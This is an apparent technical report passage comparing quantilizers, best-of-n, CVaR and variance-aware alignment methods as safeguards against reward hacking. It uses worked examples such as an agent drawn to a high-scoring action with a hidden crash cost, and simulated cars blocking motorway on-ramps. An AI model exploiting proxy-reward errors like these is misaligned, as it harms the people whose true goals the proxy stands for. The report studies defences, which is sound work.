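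It earns less proxy utility under that bound, as the optimality result implies:

| | 0.1-quantilizer | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0 | 0.001 |
| Probability of B | 0 | 0.106 |
| Probability of C | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| Probability of D | 0.490 | 0.391 |
| Probability of E | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Expected proxy utility | 5.94 | 5.52 |
| Expected true value | 3.94 | 3.53 |

Best-of-10 does worse because about one batch in nine contains nothing better than B. A larger batch fixes this if the agent doesn't always take the top action. An agent that draws 100 actions and picks one at random from the top ten also has a cap of 10, and its expected proxy utility is within 0.01 of the quantilizer's.

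Raising n in best-of-n is riskier, because n sets both the number of draws and the strength of optimisation. In the running example, the expected true value rises from 1.894 at n = 1 to 3.53 at n = 10, then falls to −4.1 at n = 100. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can behave this way in general, doing well if the developer tunes n to the reward model's error but getting worse once n passes a critical value. The paper's tests on language models also found this decline. Its alternative method uses rejection sampling with a separate setting for caution, so that extra draws beyond a certain point do no harm. A quantilizer run by sampling has the same advantage, since q limits the optimisation however large the batch is.

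Huang and colleagues measure error by its mean square under the base distribution rather than by the average overstatement k. This limits the expected cost to the square root of the product of the mean squared error and the policy's average ratio to γ. In the running example, the mean squared error is 0.001 × 200² = 40 and the 0.1-quantilizer's average ratio is 6.67, so the limit is about 16. This is much weaker than the limit of 2 from k because squaring gives extra weight to rare, enormous errors. If the proxy instead overstated every action's utility by 0.2, k and its limit of 2 would stay the same, but the limit from the squared error would be about 0.5. A designer who has both measurements can use the lower limit.

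Best-of-n has a higher win rate than the quantilizer for a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a comparison often used in language-model research. The win rate is a policy's chance of outscoring a draw from the reference policy, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* finds that best-of-n comes close to the best possible win rate for a given divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1) and that the usual logarithmic formula for the divergence gives an upper limit. For n = 10, these limits are 91% and 1.40. If scores vary continuously, a quantilizer with a divergence of 1.40 has q = 0.25 and a win rate of only 88%.

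The measures rank the policies differently because the average log ratio can stay small while the largest ratio is huge. Suppose a policy follows γ 99% of the time and otherwise takes an action with a base probability of 1 in 10³⁰. Its divergence would be about 0.63, less than half that of best-of-10, but its largest ratio would be 10²⁸, so its worst-case cost would be 10²⁸ times k. A designer worried about hidden costs should therefore use the largest ratio, and by that measure the quantilizer is better.

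### Discarding the very top actions

If the highest-scoring actions are the ones to doubt, a cautious agent might discard them and draw from the next best. In the running example, an agent that discarded the top 0.001 of γ and drew from the next 0.1 would take D 49% of the time and C 51%, for a true value of 4.98, compared with the quantilizer's 3.94.

*Would it help to cut off the top few percent* says that trimming would probably make a quantilizer safer, given a sensible utility function and a good base distribution, but that proving this would need many extra assumptions. The running example shows why. If all the hidden cost were on D instead of E, the trimmed agent would still have an expected hidden cost of 2, and its true value would be 2.98, while the quantilizer's would still be 3.94. A designer who knows only k can't tell whether the cost is on D or E. Trimming gives up 0.96 of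 proxy utility and leaves the cost limit unchanged.

Trimming is right if the expected true value of an action falls as its score rises beyond some point. Whether this happens depends on the kind of error. If errors and true values are independent and normally distributed, actions with higher scores always have higher true values on average, as well as larger errors. The top actions are therefore still the best on average, even though their scores overstate their value.

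Rare, very large errors can instead make a higher-scoring action worth less on average. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 99% of the scores are exact. The other 1% are too high by an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An action that scores 3.4 is then worth about 3.1 on average, and one that scores 4 is worth about 2.3. An action that scores 5 is worth less than 0.1, because nearly all the actions with that score are ordinary ones whose scores include a large error.

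A designer who knew all this would have no reason to quantilize, because the best policy would be to always take an action that scores about 3.4. But that policy depends heavily on the assumed error rate. A designer who believed that only 0.01% of the scores were wrong would aim for a score of about 4.45 and expect a true value of 4.2. If the error rate were actually 1%, they would get 0.7.

Partial knowledge of where the hidden cost lies can justify reducing the probability of suspect actions without removing them. Suppose the designer thinks the cost could be 20 times as concentrated on actions that score above 50 as on the rest. Under the worst-case argument, the cap on those actions is then 20 times lower, which is equivalent to dividing their base probability by 20 before quantilizing. Removing them altogether makes sense only if the designer is sure that no such score can be genuine,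 in which case the trusted distribution should not have included them.

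## Caution by modelling uncertainty about the reward

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the proxy utilities and ignores how reliable each one is. Designers often have evidence about this reliability. For example, if ten reward models agree about one answer but disagree widely about another, the second answer's score deserves less trust. Designers can use such evidence by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward, maximising CVaR over a reward posterior, or keeping the policy close to a reference policy, especially on actions whose rewards are most uncertain.

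For the running example, suppose the designer has ten equally credible candidate reward functions. All ten match the proxy utility on classes A to D. Nine score E at 100, and the tenth counts the crash and scores E at −100. The scores for E then have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 60.

### Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation

The simplest cautious rule picks the action with the highest value of

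mean score − b × standard deviation of the scores.

The rule still picks E at b = 1, where E scores 20 and D scores 6. It switches to D at b = 1.23, and at b = 1.5 E's score has fallen to −10.

Language model developers more often subtract a multiple of the variance. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes methods that calculate this variance from several reward models' scores for each answer and subtract the penalty before training the policy. The developer has to keep all the reward models in memory. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also describes a stricter rule, which gives each answer the lowest of its scores from the models. Under that rule, E scores −100.

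The standard deviation and the variance both penalise scores above the mean as heavily as scores below it. Suppose nine candidates score an action at 6 and the tenth scores it at 206. The action is at least as good as D under every candidate, but its standard deviation is also 60. With b = 1.5, its penalised score is 26 − 90 = −64, so the rule ranks it below D.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, apply the penalty to a whole policy instead of to single actions. Let R̂(a) be the estimated reward of action a, σ(a) the standard deviation of the error in that estimate, and d(a) the difference between the action's new probability and its probability under the reference policy. If the errors on different actions are independent, the objective is

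Σ R̂(a)d(a) − b × √(Σ σ²(a)d²(a)).

The first term is the estimated gain over the reference policy, and the square root is the standard deviation of the error in that gain. Doubling every d(a) doubles both terms. Maximising the objective therefore gives a direction for the change, but the only sizes it can select are zero and the largest possible.

Their Theorem 2.2 gives a probability of at least 1 − exp(−N/b²) that, with N actions, the largest penalised gain is at most the largest true gain. This can't be right, because the guaranteed probability falls as the penalty grows. This report checked the statement against the proof, which limits the total error, measured in standard deviations, to √(N ln(1/δ)) with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Setting b equal to that limit gives δ = exp(−b²/N), so the theorem should have b²/N in place of N/b².

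With N = 100 and b = 5, the stated probability is 98%. But if all 100 true rewards are zero, the inequality holds only when the total error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) is at most 5 standard deviations. With 100 independent errors, this total is nearly always between 8 and 12 standard deviations, so the inequality almost never holds.

Once the inverted ratio is corrected, b has to grow with the square root of N. For a single policy chosen in advance, b = 1.65 would give 95% confidence. The optimiser needs a much larger b because it chooses its policy after seeing the estimates, so it can pick one that the errors favour. With a million prompt–answer pairs, b would have to be above 1,000. Under such a penalty, the best policy is the reference policy unless the true differences between actions are large compared with the errors.

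### Maximising CVaR over a reward posterior

Brown and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

w × mean + (1 − w) × CVaR,

where both terms summarise the policy's expected values under the candidate reward functions. At w = 1 only the mean counts, and at w = 0 only the CVaR does. When the agent knows how its environment works, the problem is a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

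In the running example, always choosing E has a CVaR of −100 at 10%. For a larger worst fraction β, its CVaR is 100 − 20/β, which exceeds D's 6 once β is above about 21%. The designer therefore has to pick a worst fraction that suits the probability of the candidate that counts the crash. If only one candidate in a hundred counted it, E's CVaR at 10% would be 80, and the agent would choose E.

If the values under the candidates follow a normal distribution, CVaR at 10% equals the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations, so it ranks policies as the first rule would with b = 1.755. The two measures differ when the distribution is lopsided. For E, the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations is −25, while the CVaR is −100. CVaR also doesn't penalise unusually high values, so the action that scores 6 or 206 has a CVaR of 6 at 10%, the same as D. Javed and colleagues show that the entropic risk measure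 is another option, with the practical advantage that, unlike CVaR, it is differentiable everywhere.

A CVaR maximiser may have reason to randomise, which an expected-value maximiser never needs to do. Suppose there are two equally likely candidate reward functions. Action X is worth 10 under the first and −10 under the second, and action Y is the reverse. Either action alone has a CVaR of −10 at 50%, but tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 0 under both candidates, so its CVaR is 0. Brown and colleagues find this kind of hedging in a factory problem, where an agent must decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Leaving the parts alone costs little on average but might be very expensive. The agent never replaces anything at w = 1, but at w = 0 it always replaces the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of middle-aged ones.

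The agent can also apply CVaR to its gain over a demonstrator instead of to its total value. Brown and colleagues compare the two in a grid where a demonstrator walked only on white cells, leaving it unclear how bad the red cells are. At w = 0, an agent that applies CVaR to total value takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells may be bad too. An agent that applies it to the gain over the demonstrator avoids red cells, because the demonstrator never took that risk. Javed and colleagues point out that such an agent imitates the demonstrator where it is uncertain about the reward and departs from the demonstrator where its posterior leaves little uncertainty.

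The posterior depends on modelling choices. In the grid example, Brown and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator makes occasional mistakes, and the agent that looked at total value departed from the demonstration in one state. When they assumed a more reliable demonstrator, that agent followed the demonstration in every state.

A designer can also apply CVaR to luck instead of to uncertainty about the reward function. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) take the reward function as known and replace each reward x that the agent collects with t − max(0, t − x)/β, choosing the threshold t that gives the highest total. Ordinary learning algorithms can then optimise the transformed rewards. As before, caution about luck alone gives no reason to avoid E.

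### Limiting distance from the reference policy

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's main proposal replaces the penalty with a limit on how far the policy may move, and changes count for more on actions whose rewards are more uncertain. They assume that the estimate R̂(a) equals the true reward r(a) plus an error, and that the errors are independent across actions and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ²(a). In the terms used so far, R̂ is the proxy utility and r is the true value.

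They compare two policies, which both maximise the estimated reward:

- The vanilla policy must satisfy Σ d²(a) ≤ ε.
- The variance-aware policy must satisfy Σ σ²(a)d²(a) ≤ ε′, where ε′ is ε times the smallest variance. This makes its permitted region no larger than the vanilla one.

Theorem 2.4 states that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the vanilla policy to have a true value at or below that of the reference policy. This probability, called the risk, is taken over the random errors in the reward estimate. The theorem compares how often the two policies fail to improve on the reference policy, but not how much they lose when they fail.

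The proof has four steps:

1. Solve both problems. The vanilla policy changes each probability by R̂(a) × √(ε/Σ R̂²). The variance-aware policy changes it by (R̂(a)/σ²(a)) × √(ε′/Σ(R̂²/σ²)).
2. Find when each policy fails. The square roots are positive, so they affect only the size of the true gain and not its sign. The vanilla policy fails when Σ R̂r ≤ 0, and the variance-aware policy fails when Σ R̂r/σ² ≤ 0.
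3. Calculate the probabilities. Both sums are normally distributed. The vanilla sum has mean Σ r² and variance Σ σ²r². The variance-aware sum has a mean and a variance that both equal Σ(r²/σ²). If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the risks are Φ(−Σ r²/√(Σ σ²r²)) for the vanilla policy and Φ(−√(Σ(r²/σ²))) for the variance-aware policy.
4. Compare them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ r² = Σ (r/σ)(σr) ≤ √(Σ(r²/σ²)) × √(Σ σ²r²). Dividing by the last factor shows that the variance-aware risk is no higher.

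The limits ε and ε′ drop out at step 2, so the theorem does not depend on the rule for matching them. The theorem compares only the directions in which the two policies move.

### What the proof leaves out

The checks in this part are original to this report, except where a source is cited. Step 1 ignores two requirements: the changes d(a) must add up to zero, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, and no probability may be negative. The changes in step 1 add up to zero only if the estimated rewards, or those rewards divided by their variances, also add up to zero.

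A case with two equally good actions shows the problem. If both have a true reward of 1 and the variances are 1 and 9, the formulas in step 3 give a risk of 26% for the vanilla policy and 15% for the variance-aware policy. But every policy has a true value of 1, so none can do better or worse than the reference. The formulas also depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to both true rewards doesn't affect the choice, but it reduces both calculated risks to almost zero.

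Restoring the first requirement changes step 1. The vanilla policy now changes each probability in proportion to R̂(a) minus the average estimate. The variance-aware policy changes it in proportion to (R̂(a) − C)/σ²(a), where C is the average of the estimates weighted by 1/σ².

Take three options with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and variances of 9, 1 and 1. For the vanilla policy, the true gain has the same sign as R̂(3) − R̂(1). This difference has mean 2 and variance 10, so the risk is Φ(−0.632), or about 26%. For the variance-aware policy, the weighted average of the true rewards is 1.42, and the true gain has the same sign as

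−0.158 R̂(1) − 0.421 R̂(2) + 0.579 R̂(3).

The mean and the variance of this sum are both 0.737, so the risk is Φ(−0.858), or about 20%. The published formulas would give 1.3% for both policies, because they omit the uncertainty about option 1, whose true reward is zero.

The inequality holds in general once the sum is restored. Let r̄ be the plain average of the true rewards and c their weighted average. The differences r − r̄ add up to zero, so Σ(r − r̄)² = Σ(r − r̄)(r − c), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies as before. Banerjee and colleagues prove a broader result in the current version of *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, which they first posted in 2024 and have since rewritten. Their theorem restores the sum for each prompt and allows the errors on different answers to be correlated. It also shows that, among quadratic distance limits, the one weighted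 by the covariance of the errors gives the lowest risk.

In the three-option example with typical estimates, the variance-aware policy raises the probability of option 3 mostly by lowering that of option 2, and only slightly changes that of the uncertain option 1. This kind of caution keeps uncertain actions near their reference probability rather than avoiding them, which is reassuring only if the reference policy handles them well.

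Caution also reduces the gain when the estimates are good. If the estimates in the example were exactly right, the vanilla policy would gain 1.41 × √ε and the variance-aware policy only 0.86 × √ε.

A variance penalty can raise the risk as well as lower it. Under the noise model, high variance does not indicate that an action is bad, since its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose the optimiser subtracts 0.1σ² from each estimate and then follows the vanilla rule. With variances of 9, 1 and 1, where the uncertain option is the worst, the risk falls from 26% to 19%. With variances of 1, 1 and 9, where the uncertain option is the best, it rises to 35%. The variance-aware policy has a risk of 20% in both cases. A variance penalty makes sense when high-variance options tend to have inflated scores, which is not the case under the noise model.

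Dividing by the variance can be justified without risk aversion. Suppose the designer believes, before seeing any estimates, that true rewards are normally distributed around some average with variance τ². The best guess at an action's true reward is then that average plus a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the difference between the estimate and the average. When the estimate's noise variance σ² is much larger than τ², this fraction is close to τ²/σ², and a vanilla policy that used these best guesses would move in nearly the same direction as the variance-aware policy. Much of the benefit of dividing by the variance then comes from interpreting the estimates correctly.

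### How small a small step is

The requirement that no probability be negative is harder to restore. The formulas hold only if the step is too short to push any probability to zero. A vanilla step always meets this condition if its length, √ε, is less than the smallest reference probability.

In the running example, that length is 0.001. If each class is treated as a single action, γ is the reference policy, and the errors have a standard deviation of 60 on E and 1 on the other classes, a vanilla step of length 0.001 raises E's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0019 and reduces the expected true value by 0.092. The variance-aware step under the matching limit raises E's probability by less than 1% and raises the expected true value by 0.003. A variance-aware step about 50 times as long is still sure to keep every probability positive, but it would gain only about 0.14, compared with the 0.1-quantilizer's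 gain of 2.05 over the imitator.

The ordering can reverse when the steps are larger. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial problems, with a limit 200 times the largest the theorem covers. The variance-aware policy was still safer on average, but it was the riskier of the two in one problem.

Language models are always in this region. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments the model produces one at a time). For an answer of even a hundred tokens, that product can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to distinguish from zero. Banerjee and colleagues say that no usable step is short enough to meet the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the method on language models, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

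The weights must also be accurate. The theorem takes the variances as known, but in practice the developer estimates them from an ensemble. On another set of artificial problems, Banerjee and colleagues found a risk of 3.4% for the vanilla policy and 0.8% for the variance-aware policy with exact variances. When they estimated the variances from five models, the risk rose to 2.3%. With three models it was 5.2%, which is higher than when the policy ignored uncertainty altogether.

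### The version with a logarithmic limit

Language model training usually limits KL divergence instead of squared distance. Theorem 2.7 in the 2025 paper adapts the method by limiting the policy's average of σ²(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π is the new policy and π₀ the reference. According to the theorem, the best policy is proportional to

π₀(a) × exp(R̂(a)/(bσ²(a))),

where b now sets how strictly the limit applies. The paper's language model experiments use the training objective that corresponds to this limit.

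The theorem's formula is wrong unless all the variances are equal. (This check, too, is this report's own working.) The proof starts from the average of R̂(a) − bσ²(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) and divides each term by bσ²(a). Dividing a whole sum by one number leaves its maximum in the same place, but dividing each term by a different number gives a different problem. The correct solution is

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp((R̂(a) − μ)/(bσ²(a)) − 1),

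where μ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The missing μ matters because, without it, adding the same amount to every estimated reward changes the action probabilities. Suppose two actions each have an estimated reward of 1 and a reference probability of one half, but their variances are 1 and 4. With b = 1, the published formula gives the lower-variance action a probability of 68%. If both estimated rewards were 11, that probability would be 99.97%, even though the estimates would still be equal.

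The correct solution gives 74% in both cases. This is still odd, because the policy moves away from the reference even though this can't raise its estimated reward. It moves because the weighted average in the limit, unlike a KL divergence, can be negative. The average is 0 at the reference policy and −0.39 at the 74% policy, so moving probability from the uncertain action to the certain one counts in the policy's favour.

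In their rewritten method, Banerjee and colleagues subtract a baseline before dividing by the variance, so the result no longer depends on where the scale's zero is set. They also tested a squared-distance version of the variance-weighted KL limit on artificial problems with 100 options. When the reference policy was very uneven, this version did no better than the reference in 37% of draws, compared with 19% for the vanilla policy, because weighting by the reference probabilities as well as the variances turned the step away from the safest direction.

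### When every model makes the same mistake

All three constructions measure uncertainty by disagreement between candidates, so they miss any error that all the candidates share. If all ten candidates in the running example scored E at 100, the standard deviation of E's score would be zero and its CVaR would be 100 at every level. The penalty rule and the CVaR rule would both choose E, as the maximiser does. The variance-aware policy would treat E's score as certain and move towards E.

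Partly shared errors have a similar effect. Suppose ten models score an answer, each model's error has a standard deviation of 10, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. The ten scores will typically have a standard deviation of only about 3.2, and the developer sees only this spread. The error in their average has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so averaging barely reduces the error.

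In practice, the models in an ensemble will probably share errors. Banerjee and colleagues measured disagreement among ten models that were small output layers on one frozen network, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and all ten learned from the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. If the frozen network doesn't represent some flaw in an answer, or if no comparison involves that flaw, none of the output layers can penalise it.

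Taking the lowest score has the same weakness. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, it works provided at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. If ten models each independently overestimated half of all answers, all ten would overestimate about one answer in a thousand. An optimiser that searched a million answers would still find nearly a thousand such answers, or half a million if the models all made the same errors.

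Errors can also be shared between actions. Suppose a policy moves a total probability of 0.1 onto 100 variants of the same scheme, and the error on each variant has a standard deviation of 60. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel, and the error in the policy's value would have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the variants all had the same flaw, and so the same error, that standard deviation would be 6. The covariance in the rewritten theorem can represent shared errors, but Banerjee and colleagues set the correlations to zero in their experiments because they had no estimate of them.

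Brown and colleagues write that their method doesn't guarantee safety, and that it makes a policy robust only to the agent's uncertainty about its learned model of the demonstrator's reward function.

### Bias and rare, large errors

A shared error can cancel the variance-aware policy's advantage and even make it the riskier policy. The next table gives this report's own calculations for the same three options, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and variances of 9, 1 and 1, again for small steps.

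| Errors in the estimates | Vanilla risk | Variance-aware risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and unbiased, as the theorem assumes | 26% | 20% |
| As above, but every estimate of option 2 is 1 too high | 26% | 36% |
| As above, but every estimate of option 2 is 3 too high | 26% | 73% |
| Unbiased, but option 1 has rare, large errors | 3% | 16% |

In the second and third rows, option 2 looks reliable because its variance is low, so the variance-aware policy shifts probability to it from the better option 3. The vanilla policy also shifts probability to option 2, but it takes equal amounts from options 1 and 3, so the policy's true value does not change.

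The last row keeps all the variances the same and changes only the shape of one error. The estimate of option 1 is exactly right 99% of the time. Otherwise it is 30 too high or 30 too low, with equal probability, which gives the same variance of 9. The variance-aware policy treats option 1 as unreliable and largely ignores an estimate that is nearly always correct. The vanilla policy uses it and fails less often. (When the rare error does occur, the vanilla policy loses more, but the risk in Theorem 2.4 doesn't count the size of a loss.)

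This matters because hidden costs in the running example resemble the last row more than the first. Class E is a rare, very large error, which a variance summarises poorly. The error might not appear in any of ten models, and if it appeared in one, the variance would be large but wouldn't indicate the error's probability or direction.

Some risk-averse methods avoid assuming a distribution of outcomes. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that builds a set of outcomes containing the true one with, say, 90% probability, and chooses the action whose worst result within the set is best. The paper proves that, with 90% probability, the result is at least as good as that worst case, whatever the distribution. The method needs past cases with known outcomes from the same source as the new ones. To apply it to an uncertain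 reward function, a designer would need examples whose true reward is known, including examples of the harm that the proxy utility misses. The guarantee covers only value at risk, so it does not limit the losses in the remaining 10% of cases.

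## Putting the two guarantees on one scale

CVaR is the average outcome within the worst stated fraction of cases. It is also the lowest average that an imagined opponent can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if the opponent may not multiply any probability by more than one over that fraction. This second definition is called the dual form. A quantilizer's probability cap sets the same limit, so the quantilizer's cost bound and the CVaR optimiser's guarantee follow from the same mathematics, applied to actions in the first case and to beliefs about the reward in the second.

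### The probability cap and the dual form of CVaR

The three-outcome example from the start shows how the dual form works. The outcomes were 10, 0 and −40, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. For a CVaR at 10%, the opponent may multiply each probability by up to 10. The opponent raises the probability of −40 to its limit of 0.5 and gives the other 0.5 to the outcome 0, leaving none for 10. The average is then −20, the same CVaR as before.

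The opponent always does best by starting with the worst outcomes and giving each as much probability as its limit allows. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives the reason in an exchange argument. If a better outcome still has some probability while a worse one is below its limit, moving probability from the better to the worse can't raise the average. This is the greedy argument for quantilization with the order of outcomes reversed.

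Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, places CVaR in a larger family of risk measures that meet a short list of consistency conditions. Each measure in the family equals a worst-case average over a set of alternative distributions, sometimes with a penalty for distance from the original distribution. For CVaR over the worst fraction α of outcomes, the set contains every distribution that gives each event at most 1/α times its original probability.

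To apply this to a quantilizer, take the base distribution γ as the original distribution and q as the fraction. The set then contains exactly the policies that obey the probability cap. Three results follow for policies in this set:

- The highest possible expected proxy utility is the average proxy utility of the best fraction q of γ. The quantilizer attains it.
- The highest possible expected hidden cost is the average hidden cost of the costliest fraction q of γ. The quantilizer can't exceed it.
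- The lowest possible expected true value is the average true value of the worst fraction q of γ.

For q = 0.1 in the running example, these figures are 5.94, 2 and −0.01. The last is the floor for any policy under the cap, including one that ranks actions badly. The quantilizer's floor is much higher, at 5.94 − 2 = 3.94, because it ranks actions by a proxy utility that is mostly right.

The bound k/q is a looser version of the second result. The costliest fraction q contributes at most k to the average cost under γ, so the average cost within that fraction is at most k/q. The two bounds are equal only when all the cost lies within a fraction q of the base distribution, as when only E is costly. If the proxy instead overstated every action by 0.2, the costliest tenth would have an average cost of 0.2, while k/q would still be 2. A designer who knows how hidden costs are distributed under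 γ can therefore use the tighter bound, even without knowing which actions have those costs.

### What a known second moment adds

A designer might know the mean squared cost under γ (its second moment) but not the whole distribution. An average is never more than the square root of the average square, and the squared costs in the costliest fraction contribute at most the whole mean squared cost. Together these give

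expected hidden cost ≤ √(mean squared cost / q).

This limit grows more slowly than k/q as q shrinks. Dividing q by 100 multiplies k/q by 100 but this limit by only 10. This limit is lower than k/q when the mean squared cost is less than k²/q.

In the running example the mean squared cost is 40 and k² is 0.04, so the new limit is lower only for q below 0.001. At q = 0.1 it is 20, ten times the limit from k. (Huang and colleagues' limit of 16 was a little lower because it used the average ratio to γ instead of the largest.)

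The second moment of the cost is more useful when errors are common and moderate. Suppose the proxy utility and the true value are both normally distributed under γ, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. The 0.1-quantilizer has an expected proxy utility of 1.755. The base cost is 0.178, so k/q is 1.78 and the guaranteed value is about −0.03, slightly worse than imitation. The second moment, or mean squared cost, is 0.1, which limits the quantilizer's expected cost to 1 and raises the guaranteed value to about 0.76.

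### Bounds from a correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different measurement, the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward under a base policy. They require r to be positive, reasoning that designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. In a traffic simulator, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes as long as cars drive much as people do. But a policy that maximised average speed made the cars it controlled block the motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

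Their theorem covers any policy that never does what the base policy would never do:

true gain / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured from the base policy, and σ_R and σ_U are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is one less than the average, under the new policy, of the ratio of its action probabilities to the base policy's. For a q-quantilizer, χ² is at most 1/q − 1. In tasks with many steps, the ratio instead compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there.

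The proof uses the same kind of step as the second-moment bound. If both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the proxy minus r times the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average of this difference by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly over all true rewards with the given correlation, mean and standard deviation. If z is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain in standard deviations is at least

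r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²).

This follows from splitting the standardised true reward into r times the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The proxy part contributes r × z for certain. Only the remainder can be adversarial, and the part of the policy's shift that the proxy explains, z², can't also move the remainder. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the earlier theorem can guarantee a gain of at most 0.8 standard deviations, whatever the proxy gain, while the later one can guarantee up to 1.5.

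The next table applies each kind of knowledge to a 0.1-quantilizer in the two examples. An imitator's true value is 1.894 in the running example and 0 in the normal one.

| What the designer knows | Guaranteed value, running example | Guaranteed value, normal example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of hidden costs | 3.94 | 0.97 |
| Base cost k | 3.94 | −0.03 |
| Mean squared cost | −14.1 | 0.76 |
| Correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem | none | 0.50 |
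| Correlation, Liu and colleagues' theorem | none | 0.52 |
| *Actual true value* | *3.94* | *1.58* |

The correlation theorems give no guarantee in the running example because the correlation there is −0.68. Classes A to D have exact scores, but correlation depends on squared deviations, and E is extreme enough to outweigh the other four classes combined. The correlation would be positive only if E's base probability were below about 1 in 5,300. A designer who drew 1,000 actions and missed E would measure a correlation of exactly 1.

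A positive correlation doesn't ensure a useful bound either. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. They therefore rely on experiments to show that the bound is often positive in practice. Liu and colleagues add that the worst case is unlimited for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, just as Carey found for actions that no demonstrator takes.

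### Why the choice of distance limit matters

The information required about the hidden cost depends on how the policy is kept close to γ. Capping the largest ratio requires only the average cost, limiting chi-squared divergence requires the mean squared cost, and limiting KL divergence requires the average of an exponential of the cost. Rare, enormous costs inflate this last average the most. The KL case also comes from Rockafellar's theory, with KL divergence as the penalty for distance.

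We can compare the three methods by measuring how far the 0.1-quantilizer is from γ under each one and using that distance as the limit. We then find the policy with the highest expected proxy utility within each limit.

| What is limited | Limit | Probability of E | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio to γ | 10 | 0.010 | 3.94 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 5.67 | 0.070 | −3.8 |
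| KL divergence | 1.75 | 0.347 | −33 |

All three limits allow the 0.1-quantilizer, but the KL and chi-squared limits also allow policies that score higher on the proxy by taking E more often. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend chi-squared over KL for a similar reason. Making an action 1,000 times as likely counts as about 7 in the average that defines KL divergence and about 1,000 in the chi-squared average, while the ratio cap forbids it.

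This ordering results from where the cost falls in the running example. A chi-squared limit would work well if the errors were like those in the normal example, because it allows a few large ratios where the proxy gain justifies them.

### The same factor applied to beliefs

For a risk-averse optimiser, the dual form applies to the posterior over reward functions. If CVaR averages over the worst fraction β of that posterior, a policy's CVaR is its expected value under the least favourable reweighting of the posterior that multiplies no reward function's probability by more than 1/β. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes CVaR as an expectation under a worst-case distribution that can increase the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount.

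A CVaR at 5% therefore protects against a posterior that understates the probability of a bad candidate by a factor of up to 20. Suppose the posterior gives a 1% chance that E causes a crash. The opponent can raise this to 20%, which makes E worth 80 − 20 = 60, so the optimiser still takes E. It switches to D once the posterior probability of a crash reaches 2.35%, because the opponent can then raise that to 47% and lower E's value to 6.

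The quantilizer's bound has an exact counterpart here. With a 10% chance of the crash, E's expected hidden cost under the posterior is 20. Under beliefs within a factor of 1/β of the posterior, that cost can rise to at most 20/β, so E's CVaR is 100 − 20/β when β is at least 10%. The 20 corresponds to k in the quantilizer's bound, and β to q.

However, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) points out that the opponent reweights outcomes by multiplying their probabilities, so it cannot affect events with zero probability. This is an advantage for a quantilizer, because an action absent from γ stays absent, but a weakness for a CVaR optimiser, because a reward function absent from the posterior stays absent however small β is.

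### How the guarantees differ

The variance-aware policy has a third kind of guarantee, which Theorem 2.4 states as a comparison of risks. The table shows all three guarantees side by side.

| | Quantilizer | CVaR optimiser | Variance-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the average or probability is taken over | The action drawn | Beliefs about the reward function | Random errors in the reward estimates |
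| What is bounded | The size of the expected hidden cost, at most k/q | The expected value, for all beliefs within a factor of 1/β of the posterior | The chance of doing no better than the reference policy, at most that of the vanilla policy |
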